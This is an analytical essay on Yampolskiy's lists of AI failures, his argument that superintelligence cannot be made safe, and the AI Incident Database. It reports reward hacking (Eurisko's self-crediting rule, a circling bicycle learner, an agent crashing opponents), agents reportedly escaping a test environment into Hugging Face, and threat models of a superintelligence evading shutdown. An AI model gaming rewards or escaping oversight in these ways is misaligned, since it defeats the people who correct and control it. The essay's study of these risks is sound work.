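# Roman Yampolskiy's timelines of AI failures and the argument from past failures

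## How the lists of AI failures were compiled

Roman Yampolskiy's timelines of AI failures are dated lists of cases in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems went wrong. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, released the first in 2016 and a longer one in the journal *Foresight* in 2019. Both came with a forecast that failures would grow more frequent and serious as AI became more capable, and a warning that a single failure of a superintelligent system might leave no chance of recovery. The lists also contributed to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused real-world harm.

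Yampolskiy's background is in computer security. The author's note in Mind Matters' *AI Will Fail, Like Everything Else, Eventually* (2020), a popular version of the argument, lists him as founding director of his university's Cyber Security Lab. In a later book, he urged the world to stop developing AI because nobody can control it safely, according to Courthouse News' *Uncontrollable artificial technology could lead to catastrophe, according to new book*.

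Much of the argument depends on how general a system is. All the failures on the lists are failures of narrow AI, which works in one domain and cannot move to another without substantial redesign. For example, Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, cannot sort mail. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) could work across domains, as a person can cook, drive or mind children after a little teaching. A superintelligence would be more capable than humans in every domain.

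### The 2016 list

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) lists sixteen failures by year, from 1959 to 2016. The second author's name, "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft Corporation, seems to be a joke about the company's spelling software, and the acknowledgements refer to a single "author".

The press reports many AI failures, but according to the paper, most turn out to have causes other than a failure of the system's intelligence. The popular version gives bugs in code and mistakes in design as examples. Yampolskiy therefore included only failures of the intelligence that a system's designers meant it to exhibit. He excluded hacking and other intentional causes, and listed only the first occurrence of each failure, although the same problems often recur in later years. He also excluded accidents with industrial robots, reasoning that such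 machines had killed people since the early days of robotics without any intelligence of theirs being to blame.

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker divide failures of intelligence into those that arise while a system is learning and those that arise while it is performing. In the learning phase, a system may pick up a function that only correlates with the one its designers wanted. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described a program in 1998 that was learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a target. It earned reward for getting closer and lost none for moving away, so it rode in circles. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker mention a range of possible causes for failures in the performance phase but give no example. One entry on their list that would fit is the voice assistant that in 2011 was told "call me an ambulance" and began to address its user as Ambulance. The two phases can overlap, since some systems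 keep learning while people use them.

Only three of the sixteen entries predate 2010. The General Problem Solver, a 1959 program that its makers hoped would handle problems of any kind, failed to solve real-world ones. Eurisko, a 1982 program for making discoveries, found a way to cheat when one of its rules earned a high score by attaching its own name to valuable finds. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported a nuclear attack. The next entry, 27 years later, is the "flash crash" of May 2010. Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) write in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* that automated trading took the Dow Jones index down about 9% for 36 minutes.

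The list has one entry each for 2011 and 2013, four for 2015 and six for 2016. In 2015, a robot at a Volkswagen plant killed a worker, image-tagging software labelled black people as gorillas, an automatic email writer proposed inappropriate replies, and a filter failed to keep adult content out of YouTube's app for children. Three of the 2016 entries are a Tesla whose occupant died in a crash while Autopilot, its driver-assistance software, was on; Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that became abusive on Twitter; and a security robot that ran into a child. The other three are a program for predicting reoffending that "acted racist", video-game characters that built weapons their designers had not authorised, and a champion-level Go program that lost a game.

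### The 2019 list

In the journal version, *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples*, sole author Yampolskiy (2018) called the work a "first attempt to assemble a public data set of AI failures". *Foresight* published the article online in November 2018 and in print in March 2019, so it is usually dated 2019. By then, according to Scott and Yampolskiy, the list had grown to "several dozen failures".

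The definition of an AI failure had also widened to any occasion on which a system does not perform at an acceptable level, still excluding hacking and other intentional causes. The 2016 rule required a compiler to decide whether the intended intelligence had failed, whereas under the new one it is enough that somebody finds the result inadequate. For example, the paper added a neural network that the researcher Janelle Shane trained on 240 popular Christmas carols in 2017, which then wrote bad carols. The AI Incident Database's *Bad AI-Written Christmas Carols* now carries a notice that the case does not meet the database's criteria and counts only as an "issue". The database's *Report 2471* records that the ambulance misunderstanding from the older list now also counts only as an "issue".

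The paper's catalogue of causes, which includes unrepresentative training data, is more useful to an engineer than the dates on a timeline. A system that learns from examples tends to do badly on cases that the examples left out. An online beauty contest in 2016 is a likely instance. Its organisers wanted an AI judge free of human bias, but only one of the 44 winners it picked had dark skin. Scott and Yampolskiy report that observers suspected the training photographs contained few dark faces. That was speculation, but even a suspected cause of this sort suggests a check to run before release.

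### The lists as data

Yampolskiy gave no repeatable procedure for finding failures. The notes to the 2016 list cite mostly news stories and Wikipedia articles, and the acknowledgements thank Facebook and Twitter contacts for supplying examples. The note for the flash crash cites the wrong story, a Gawker piece about the program for predicting reoffending. TechRepublic later drew partly on Yampolskiy's list for its own top ten failures of 2016, so material from the press returned to the press through the list.

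Several entries fit the inclusion rules poorly. Microsoft released Tay to learn from other Twitter users, and some of them deliberately provoked it, which makes the rule against intentional causes hard to apply. Yampolskiy's later co-authored papers classify such cases differently. Scott and Yampolskiy code Tay as accidental. Williams and Yampolskiy's *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) reviewed the 92 incidents then in the AI Incident Database and found some malicious intent in eight, including cases in which people manipulated bots into hate speech. The flash crash is also hard to classify. Scott and Yampolskiy trace it partly to large, strategically placed trades and code it as both accidental and malicious. The Volkswagen case, in which a robot grabbed a worker instead of a car part and crushed him against a metal plate, looks very much like the industrial accidents that the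 2016 paper had just excluded.

The entries also differ in severity. The game that the Go program, AlphaGo, lost in a match it won counts as one failure, the same as the death in the Tesla. The same paper's introduction lists AlphaGo's victory over the world champion among AI's achievements.

This matters because Yampolskiy and Spellchecker say that the timeline "has an exponential trend". In an exponential trend, a quantity multiplies by the same factor over equal periods. Readers can't estimate that factor from a list unless they know that its compiler searched every period equally hard. The popular version of 2020 covers the same years again, so it gives an idea of how much the compiler's choices matter.

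| Years | Entries in Yampolskiy and Spellchecker | Entries in Mind Matters |
|---|---|---|
| 1959–1983 | 3 | 4 |
| 1984–2009 | 0 | 0 |
| 2010–2014 | 3 | 3 |
| 2015 | 4 | 5 |
| 2016 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 16 | 20 |

The new entries are a 1977 story-writing program that had too little common sense, a medical program that rated asthma patients as lower risk, a game-playing agent that earned reward without finishing the course, and the beauty contest. These additions raised the number of failures listed for 2016 by a third, although nothing about that year had changed. The 2020 version also stops at 2016 but still repeats the remark about an exponential trend.

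The weakest part of the series is the gap from 1984 to 2009, when it lists no failures even though some occurred. Mind Matters says the timeline points to historic events such as the "AI winter", a period when the field lost funding and interest. But the bicycle program dates from 1998, and a 1999 paper discussed a learning agent that repeatedly touched a football to collect credit for possession. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker cite both just before their list but include neither in it. Scott and Yampolskiy add a 1997 program that played a kind of tic-tac-toe on an infinite board and won by requesting moves so far away that its opponents' software crashed.

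Six of the sixteen entries come from the year in which Yampolskiy compiled the list, when the stories were new and easy to find. Recording only first occurrences limits the list further, because it shows how many kinds of failure have turned up but not how often they happen. More deaths in cars on Autopilot, for example, would not add an entry. The number of kinds also depends on what counts as AI. Yampolskiy acknowledges in the 2016 paper that the list could grow almost without end, and that on the most extreme reading any program with an "if statement" is narrow AI and all its bugs are AI failures.

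The lists show that AI systems have failed in many ways, some of them fatal. Measuring a growth rate would require a fixed definition of failure, an equally thorough search of every year, a count of repeated failures and an estimate of how much people used the systems. Scott and Yampolskiy nevertheless describe the longer list as highlighting "exponentially increasing frequency and severity", which goes beyond the original remark. The entry with the worst potential outcome on the 2016 list is the false nuclear alarm of 1983.

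### Two follow-up papers

Peter Scott and Yampolskiy wanted a scheme that would help people choose a response to a failure and assess risks during development. They code each case by its consequences, agency, preventability and the stage of the product's life, from concept to decommissioning, when the error was introduced. Consequences may be physical, mental, emotional, financial, social or cultural, and may fall on individuals, corporations or communities. Agency runs from accidental, where nobody could reasonably have foreseen the failure, through negligent, where somebody could have, to intentional and malicious. Preventability has four grades, from trivially preventable to unpreventable. They code the Volkswagen death as physical harm to an individual, caused by negligence, preventable with some difficulty and introduced in design. An Amazon warehouse robot that punctured a container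 of bear spray gets the same codes, except that its error was introduced in testing. The codes do not record severity, so they cannot support a claim about it. The scheme also drops the earlier exclusions. Chinese software that blocks mention of the Tiananmen Square massacre does what its owners want, but Scott and Yampolskiy label it a failure because many Western observers would consider the consequences harmful. They acknowledge that judgements of agency and preventability are partly subjective.

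Williams and Yampolskiy shifted attention from the AI to the system around it, starting from normal accident theory. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who set out the theory in 1984, held that accidents are inevitable in systems that combine tight coupling with complex interaction. Coupling is tight when trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in, and interaction is complex when the parts affect one another in ways that operators cannot follow. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled. A nuclear power plant is both tightly coupled and complex, so small faults can combine into an accident that its operators do not understand. Central control makes a system less complex but couples it more tightly, and decentralisation does the reverse. Williams and Yampolskiy contrast this theory with high reliability theory, the study of organisations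 that avoid major accidents for long periods through redundancy, constant training and a culture of vigilance. They then offer tables for rating an AI component before it fails, in which high coupling with complex interaction scores "catastrophic" and low coupling with simple interaction scores low. The 2016 rules had required an accident to come from the AI's intelligence, but on this view it need not. In one worked example, they rate the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, at medium accident risk and at most about $200 of damage. After they had written that part, a similar robot wound itself into the hair of a person asleep on the floor, who needed paramedics to get free, and they added a footnote saying this was more harm than they had thought possible.

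## From past failures to a forecast of catastrophe

Yampolskiy's argument starts with failures as small as a misspelt word and ends with the possible loss of everyone. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker spread it over several parts of the 2016 paper. Put in order, it has five steps:

1. An AI designed to do some task X will eventually fail to do X.
2. Failures become more frequent and more severe as AI becomes more capable.
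3. AGI will be open to every failure of narrow AI, to combinations of those failures, and to new kinds.
4. People can recover from a failure of cybersecurity and try again, but a single failure of a superintelligent system may be final.
5. Safety must therefore be perfect, and no security system is perfect.

In the 2016 paper, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker call their claim about security systems the "Fundamental Theorem of Security". It states that every security system will eventually fail, and that anyone who has not yet seen theirs fail should "just wait longer". They give no proof, only a list of defences that people have beaten, including picked locks, emptied bank vaults and cracked cryptographic protocols. In the 2019 journal version the "Theorem" became a "Thesis", which is a fairer name. The claim is still hard to test, because it sets no deadline and so a system that has not yet failed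 can't count against it. The list also leaves out defences that held, such as a safe that was scrapped without a burglar ever opening it.

### Failure over many uses

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker admit that the first step may seem trivial, but they value it as a tool for prediction. Elementary probability supports it. Suppose that a system has the same chance *p* of failing each time someone uses it, and that the outcome of one use has no effect on the next. The chance of getting through one use without a failure is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

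1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is one in a million, this comes to about 63% after a million uses and 99.3% after five million. For any *p* above zero, it approaches 100% as the number of uses grows.

Yampolskiy gave an informal version in 2024 in *Dangers of Superintelligent AI*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. He had once proposed formal verification for AI, which means proving mathematically that software meets its specification. He later concluded that more effort could raise confidence to 99.9% and beyond but never to 100%, and that a system making a billion decisions a second for a hundred years would still go wrong. Such a system would make about three billion billion decisions. If it got 99.9% of them right, it would make a million errors a second. To keep the chance of even one error in the century below 1%, the failure rate per decision would have to be below about 3 in 10²¹.

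All this assumes that *p* stays the same. Suppose instead that the chance of failure is 1% in the first year and halves every year as engineers find and fix faults. The yearly chances are then 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, which add up to no more than 2%, so the chance of ever failing is at most 2%. This system will probably never fail, even though it isn't perfectly safe in any year. The Fundamental Theorem wrongly equates "not 100% secure" with "will eventually fail".

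If the years are independent, failure is certain in the long run only when the yearly chances add up to infinity, and even then it can take a very long time. For example, the chance of failure could be 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on. These chances add up to infinity, but it would take more than 10²⁹ years for a failure to become as likely as not. The assumption of independence can also be wrong. A fixed program that has answered a question correctly will normally answer it correctly again, so a million repetitions of the same question add almost no risk.

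Yampolskiy gives reasons to think that the risk from advanced AI would not shrink in this way. He told Fridman that such systems keep learning, eventually modify themselves, and deal with malicious people. A proof about a system's current code gives little assurance about code the system later writes for itself, and defenders have to cover every weakness because an attacker needs only one. These are good reasons to doubt that the risk would halve every year. But whether it falls fast enough depends on the particular systems and the people who maintain them, and can't be determined from the formula.

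### The scaling claim

The second step is a forecast that failures will increase "in frequency and severity proportionate to AIs' capability". The inference from the listed failures to future ones depends mostly on this scaling claim, which Mind Matters repeated almost word for word in 2020. Both versions also cover "premeditated" incidents, in which somebody makes an AI malevolent on purpose. The timeline leaves out intentional causes, so it provides no evidence for that part of the forecast.

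Neither version gives a unit of capability, so "proportionate" has no exact meaning. Taken literally, the claim implies that doubling capability would double both the number of failures and the average damage from each, which would quadruple total damage.

A more capable system usually makes fewer mistakes at the same task, which counts against the claim that failures will become more frequent. The number of failures can still rise if people use the system far more or trust it with harder work. Much of the rise then comes from exposure, the amount of use in which a failure could occur.

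Fridman objected that getting a system to do something unintended is very different from getting it to do something that kills hundreds of millions of people or ends civilisation, which he called "a big leap." Yampolskiy agreed but said that today's systems can cause only so much damage, "So when we fail, that's all we get." He said that if people build systems that can affect all of humanity, the damage will be proportionate. He later said that the accidents he had collected were always proportionate to what the system could do. A program that plays tic-tac-toe loses a game it should have drawn, and a spell checker misspells a word.

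This reply is about the greatest damage a system could do, but expected damage also depends on how likely each outcome is. Suppose a system has a one in 100 chance each year of causing a $1 million accident. Its expected cost is $10,000 a year. A more capable system might be able to cause a $100 million accident, but with a chance of only one in 100,000 each year, its expected cost would be $1,000 a year. Its worst case is a hundred times worse, but its expected damage is a tenth as large. With other probabilities, the more capable system could easily have the higher expected damage, and when the worst case is extinction, even a small probability is alarming. But that probability needs its own argument, because the size of the worst case does not establish how likely it is.

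The worst case also depends on what people connect a system to. A false alarm from the Soviet warning system on Yampolskiy's list could have contributed to a nuclear war, even though the system was crude by modern standards. AlphaGo was far more capable at its own task, but its worst possible failure was losing a game of Go.

Fridman then asked how danger could arrive without warning. He argued that models improve gradually, so people should be able to foresee the kinds of harm a new one might do and prepare defences. Yampolskiy answered that developers discover what a model can do only after they have trained it. He imagined a nine-month training run in which the model becomes superintelligent after two months, so it is already dangerous when testing begins. This is a better answer to the "big leap" than proportionality, because it describes how a leap might happen before anyone was ready.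 But it relies on the limits of testing, and his list of past failures adds no support to it.

### Incompetence and loss of control

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker call AGI a "superset" of all narrow AIs and infer that it will have a superset of their failures. That does not follow. An adult can do nearly everything a child can without making all the child's mistakes, and a general system might likewise translate and play chess without the faults of earlier translation and chess programs. The rest of the third step is more plausible. A system that works across many domains has more ways to go wrong, and Perrow's normal accident theory gives reason to expect combined failures.

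Many of the failures on the lists are weak evidence that a superintelligence would escape human control, because they record a lack of ability. The voice assistant that took "Ambulance" for its user's name, for example, did not understand English well enough. To escape, a system would need abilities such as making plans, gathering resources and getting round the people who wanted to stop it. These failures might even be reassuring, since a system that fails at ordinary tasks would probably fail at a takeover too.

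A few of the older cases are more relevant. Eurisko's self-crediting rule and the circling bicycle program both earned high scores, but not in the way their makers wanted. They are small examples of a system being competent at the wrong thing. On the podcast The Great Simplification in September 2026, Yampolskiy discussed a more serious case, in which OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. He presented it as confirmation of a 2012 prediction that AI would escape from confinement. Whether or not it confirms that prediction, it is better evidence about control than any number of misspelt words, because the agents succeeded at something they were not supposed to do.

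More examples of failure might not settle the argument. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used a group of language models to break down arguments from Fridman's podcast into their premises. One comparison is between Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who thinks that fears of catastrophe are overstated. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether people could recover from a catastrophic failure.

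LeCun also extrapolates from history. He argues that new technologies have always prompted countermeasures and that AI will too. He expects people to have AI assistants that screen out manipulative messages, much as spam filters block junk mail, and breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Where Yampolskiy sees a history of failed defences, LeCun sees people recovering and building better ones. Yampolskiy's best reply is that people survived all the failures they recovered from. That is correct, but it supports his forecast only if the first serious failure of advanced AI would be fatal, which is the point in dispute.

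A similar pattern appears in the wider debate about existential risk. Koçak and colleagues analyzed 7,477 pairs of opposing arguments to find the root disagreements, those that would remain if the others were resolved. About 40% concerned causes, 26% forecasts, and only 19% facts, roughly half the share expected from the number of factual premises. The sample comes from a single podcast, and the method maps arguments but does not test whether they are sound. Still, the results suggest that adding entries to a list of failures would not resolve most of the disagreement.

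### Whether safety is all or nothing

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker write that when cybersecurity fails, someone loses money or privacy, or perhaps a life. They consider failures of narrow AI equally severe. As Yampolskiy told Fridman, the victim of a hack gets a new password and a new credit card, but humanity could not be replaced if it were destroyed.

The contrast also rules out many of the usual ways of making software reliable. Companies often release a nearly finished program to volunteers who report its faults, but doing this with a superintelligence would be reckless. Testers can try out a safety mechanism by having a person play the AI, but only if the AI is no more capable than a person. Beyond that level, according to the 2016 paper, at most one test run is possible. So AI safety, where the paper calls success or failure "a binary option", has to prevent every successful attack,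 whereas cybersecurity tries to reduce their number.

This argument conflates the failure of a safeguard with the catastrophe that might follow. Engineers normally put several safeguards between a fault and a disaster. If three safeguards each fail independently once in a hundred times, all three will fail together once in a million. Yampolskiy could fairly object that a superintelligence would look for a way past all three at once, so their failures would not be independent.

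Some critics of the catastrophic forecast make a similar point about human intervention. They argue that even a superintelligence would need people for resources, would have to obtain access to weapons, and could not stop people from switching it off. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a 2025 philosophical analysis, offers probably the best reply. It holds that these critics underestimate a superintelligence, which could find resources without human help, hack its way to weapons, and prepare in advance for any attempt to shut it down. If a system were that capable and opposed to human control, the critics' obstacles would look flimsy. But this defence assumes extraordinary competence, and the blunders of narrow AI do nothing to support that assumption. It also leaves open what people could do before such a system exists.

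The 2016 paper reaches the same conclusion by another argument, the "Safe Human Problem". Yampolskiy and Spellchecker compare making an AGI safe to making a particular person safe to others. Education, law, religion and punishment have never produced someone who can be relied on not to lie, steal or kill, so they see little hope of doing better with a machine. Yet societies survive with unsafe people in them, and the paper's own goal for humans is only to reduce their dangerous tendencies to a level that society can survive.

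Yampolskiy explained in 2026 why he thinks this goal does not carry over. People have roughly equal power, so a group can restrain an individual, but no group could restrain something a million times smarter. If so, the case for the all-or-nothing standard depends on how much smarter the system is than the people overseeing it. The standard is much less convincing for a system that is only slightly more capable than its overseers, especially if they have good narrow tools.

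Degrees of safety would matter even if the gap were huge. A 1% chance of extinction is far better than a 50% chance, and a delay of several decades would greatly benefit everyone alive during it. Yampolskiy accepts part of this. On The Great Simplification, he said that confinement makes AI "safer, not safe" and buys time.

The host, Nate Hagens, also asked about the 99% chance of extinction often linked to Yampolskiy's name. Yampolskiy said the figure represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence, and compared it to the odds of building a perpetual motion machine. The laws of physics rule out perpetual motion, but the argument from past failures against a "perpetual safety machine", as he calls it, rests only on the observation that no complex software has stayed free of bugs. Most bugs are not catastrophes, and a system could have thousands of them without ever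 doing anything irreversible.

### From no ban to a permanent ban

In their 2016 paper, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker considered a ban on AGI but rejected it, because they saw no conceivable way to make a policy of "Don't ever build them" work. They argued that as hardware became cheaper, small teams would be able to develop AGI, and the first one might be built in a garage. Forcing everyone to live with restrictions like those of the Amish was, they wrote, "neither practical nor desirable", though they thought narrow AI could provide most of the benefits. They also accepted that awareness of the danger might reduce efforts to build AGI, as it had, at least for a time, with chemical weapons and human cloning.

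By 2024 Yampolskiy favoured a pause. He told Fridman that it should last until developers could explain how a system works, predict the steps it would take, control it, verify it and communicate with it unambiguously, however long that took. If that proved impossible, the pause would become a permanent ban. He did not expect any of this to happen. He said developers could move to another country, and within five years the necessary computing power might fit on a desktop. He called much of the proposed regulation "security theater" but supported it because red tape would divert money from computing to lawyers.

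In September 2026 he went further: "A pause is not enough. It has to be a permanent ban." A permanent ban follows from his 2024 position for anyone who is sure that the safety abilities can never exist. The larger change was in how he talked about feasibility. "Not doing things is very easy," he told Hagens. He argued that no company would stop alone, because its rivals would carry on, so the United States and China would have to press all the leading developers to stop together. He said only those two countries were training the most powerful models. He was also encouraged by a letter in which, by his estimate, 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the government to make a slowdown possible. But he said in the same interview that the cost of using AI was collapsing, and he did not explain how a ban would hold once small teams could afford to break it.

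*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares a voluntary moratorium to earlier dilemmas in arms control and dismisses it as "more an aspiration than a viable plan". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models the choice between racing and stopping for rival superpowers, with payoffs that depend on their capacity, the size of the winner's advantage and how uncertain they are. In the model, a moratorium can serve a state's own interests, but the conditions for this look narrow. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported on bills in the United States and Britain that would prohibit superintelligent AI.

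One can support a ban without accepting all of Yampolskiy's argument. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt that could last decades, on the grounds that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. It argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade governments, which is much easier to defend than the claim that failure is certain.

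Yampolskiy's Fundamental Theorem states that every security system eventually fails, which would include a permanent ban. He could answer that inspectors might catch a forbidden project before it was finished, whereas nobody could recall a superintelligence that had escaped. This is a reasonable case for a ban, but it relies on the idea that an imperfect safeguard can be worth having.

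## How the lists entered the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database (AIID) built its first dataset in 2019 by combining listings from Yampolskiy, Catherine Olsson and Sam Yoon, according to its *Database Roadmap*. Olsson had been keeping a list similar to Yampolskiy's. Yoon was a contractor for the database's sponsor, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit funded by technology companies.

The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* describes Yoon's part a little differently. Yampolskiy and Olsson supplied a set of links, and Yoon used key words from them in a series of Google searches. Yoon read the promising results on the first three pages of each search, kept those with good information about an event, and added other incidents found along the way. Yoon left out cases that were hypothetical or academic, or that had done no real harm. The links therefore supplied both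 entries and search terms, so the searches were probably less likely to find kinds of failure that neither Yampolskiy nor Olsson had noticed. The first collection had more than 1,000 reports, but neither account gives separate figures for Yampolskiy's and Olsson's contributions.

Sean McGregor, the machine-learning researcher who launched the database, wrote its founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2021). In it, he thanks the people who submitted incidents and names Yampolskiy first. He also cites the 2019 *Foresight* paper as an example of safety research that uses case studies, and credits Yampolskiy with Incident 1, in which YouTube's app for children showed them disturbing videos. The same failure is on the 2016 list. The credit means only that Yampolskiy was the first to submit a report of the incident, according to the 2020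 preprint of McGregor's paper.

The database also includes Yampolskiy's own writing among its incident reports. His 2017 Harvard Business Review article, *What Will Happen When Your Company's Algorithms Go Wrong?*, reuses much of the timeline. It is one of nine reports attached to Incident 49, the beauty contest with the AI judge, which the article's timeline covers in a single line.

Yampolskiy said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 that he had "contributed a lot" to the AI Incident Database. This is fair for the early years, and the database's *About* page still lists him among the people who contributed large numbers of incidents. But he also told Fridman that he had stopped collecting failures because there were too many. Daniel Atherton, the database's lead editor, has since contributed 902 new incidents. Yampolskiy is not in the top three on the leaderboard, where Khoa Lam, a former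 data editor, is third with 93.

### How the database works

The database's design draws much more on aviation and computer security than on Yampolskiy's work. American law requires the aviation industry to report its accidents and incidents. An accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an incident only raises the risk of an accident. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it is an accident if it burns them. Investigators' findings go into a searchable record that users can filter by features such as weather, aircraft type and phase of flight.

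McGregor's other model was Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list of software flaws. Each flaw gets its own number, so a company and a researcher can be sure they are discussing the same one. Other projects build on the numbers, for instance by scoring each flaw's severity.

McGregor thought hand-kept lists of AI failures lacked these advantages. Someone worried about a particular product had to look through links to find a relevant case, and each list was incomplete and reflected one person's viewpoint. He names the lists kept by Olsson, Roman Lutz, Patrick Hall and Charlie Pownall but not Yampolskiy's, although his criticisms apply at least as well to a timeline with one line per failure.

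In the AIID, editors file each news story or other document as a report and group all reports of the same event under a numbered incident. When McGregor wrote, Incident 3, the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, had 18 reports. People disagreed about how much the technology or the humans were to blame, and keeping several reports preserves that disagreement. Users can search the full text of every report. McGregor's search for "translate" returned 40 reports, including some about a man who was arrested after his "good morning" on social media was mistranslated as "attack them". A company about to launch a translation feature could learn from this incident to label machine translations clearly.

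The Partnership on AI's members often disagreed with one another, so McGregor did not impose a single taxonomy, and outside groups can apply their own taxonomies to the same records. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, describes the two most prominent. One, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), classifies the harm, separating tangible harms such as injury from intangible ones. The other covers the system's goals, its methods and the technical cause of the failure. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) notes that outsiders seldom know the exact cause, so experts have to infer likely causes from public reports.

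The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1* page dates the YouTube case to May 2015, but CSET's classification on the same page gives an estimated year of 2016. Anyone counting incidents by year has to choose between the two dates.

### Harm and poor performance

McGregor defined an AI incident by real-world harm or a near miss, whereas Yampolskiy's 2019 test was whether a system had performed at an acceptable level. Yampolskiy counted AlphaGo's lost game as a failure because the program was built to win at Go, but the loss caused no injury or damage. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires a harmed or nearly harmed party and normally excludes model errors without consequences, so the game would not qualify.

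The AIID accepts a case in which a scammer uses a cloned voice, because the victim loses money even if the cloning software works perfectly. Yampolskiy's rules exclude the case because the scammer acted on purpose.

Atherton and McGregor count an event as a near harm when something outside the system prevented an injury, such as a worker cutting the power to a robot that is moving dangerously. They usually do not count it if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. Yampolskiy could reasonably count both cases as poor performance.

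The two projects also treat repeated failures differently. Yampolskiy's 2016 list kept only the first occurrence of each failure. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022), McGregor, Paeth and Lam proposed recording repeats as "variants", which involve the same system as a known incident and have similar causes and harms. They wanted to cover repeated harms without making editors research each one in depth. They also added "issues", for risks that have not yet led to a harmful event.

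Because of these differences, the number of AIID incidents could rise without a rise in AI failures as Yampolskiy defined them, for example if voice-cloning scams became more common.

### The claim to be first

Yampolskiy presented the 2019 paper as the first attempt at a public dataset of AI failures. He acknowledged in Mind Matters that the AI community had already recognised the importance of learning from "What Went Wrong and Why", but that is different from publishing a collection of cases. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) dates the main efforts to document AI incidents from 2018 onwards, and Yampolskiy's first timeline appeared in 2016.

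The claim is therefore plausible if "dataset" means a dated list, but it fits the AIID better if the word means records that other people can search, cite by number and reclassify.

Several other trackers were running by 2026. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (*AIM*) of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses software to gather and classify news stories. Its coverage is broad, and in November 2026 it classed a plan by the airline Qantas to cut 850 jobs as an AI incident. Pownall founded the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC) in 2019, according to beSpacific's *AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies initiative*. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) describes AIAAIC as also covering matters such as environmental damage and misleading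 marketing. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has an AI Risk Repository, and software classifies AIID incidents by MIT's risk categories.

Of these three, only the MIT classification has a documented connection to Yampolskiy, and it is indirect. The classification covers Incident 1, which he submitted. No known document links his lists to the OECD monitor or AIAAIC, and overlapping entries would not prove a link, since all the collectors follow the same news. The collectors also do not share a definition of an AI incident, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on one as of July 2025.

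### Whether records of failure make AI safer

McGregor and Yampolskiy both repeat the warning that people who forget the past are condemned to relive it, but they expect different benefits from remembering it. McGregor's example is commercial aviation, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. He attributes the improvement partly to the industry recording and analysing what went wrong.

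The figure does not show how much of the improvement came from the records, since aircraft and training also got better. The AIID also has much less information than aviation investigators do. No general law required AI companies to report incidents to it, so it began with those the popular and research press had covered. *From Incidents to Insights* adds that the aviation model encourages people to look for technical causes, which can draw attention away from the choices of the organisations involved.

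Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a halt to the most advanced AI development, have a deeper objection. In "Will there be warning shots?", part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare AI with the Apollo programme. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, engineers who understood every component traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky coolant line, in a cabin filled with pure oxygen. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that when an AI model misbehaves, its developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what happened inside it. If so, people can learn from a catalogue of incidents what to watch for, but not how to fix it. That is still useful, because the company with the translation feature can label its output without understanding the model's inner workings.

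Yampolskiy doubts that accidents will make people stop. His 2024 paper *Against Purposeful Artificial Intelligence Failures* uses inoculation theory to argue against deliberately causing AI accidents as warnings. William McGuire developed the theory in 1961 by analogy with vaccination. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) explains that people who meet a weakened argument build up defences against stronger ones. According to *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* (2026), an inoculating message warns that an attempt at persuasion is coming and answers it in advance. A 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains found that the protection extends to arguments the message did not address.

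Yampolskiy told Fridman that accidents "kind of serve like vaccines", meaning that small AI accidents make people less responsive to later warnings. He expects people to point to an accident that killed 12, say that smoking kills more and that everyone is still here, and carry on with the research. On this view, someone who staged an accident to frighten the public would hurt people and also make the next warning easier to dismiss.

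This is a good reason not to stage accidents, but the analogy is incomplete. In McGuire's theory, people become resistant because they hear the weak argument answered. After an accident, somebody has to provide that answer, perhaps a company that explains the cause and shows that it has fixed it. If investigators find instead that nobody understood the system, the accident might persuade people that the danger is real. The supporting research is about persuasive messages, so applying it to accidents is a guess. The effect also depends on which belief the exposure strengthens, and *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* even uses the theory to recommend showing people AI failures, so that they learn to resist undue influence from AI.

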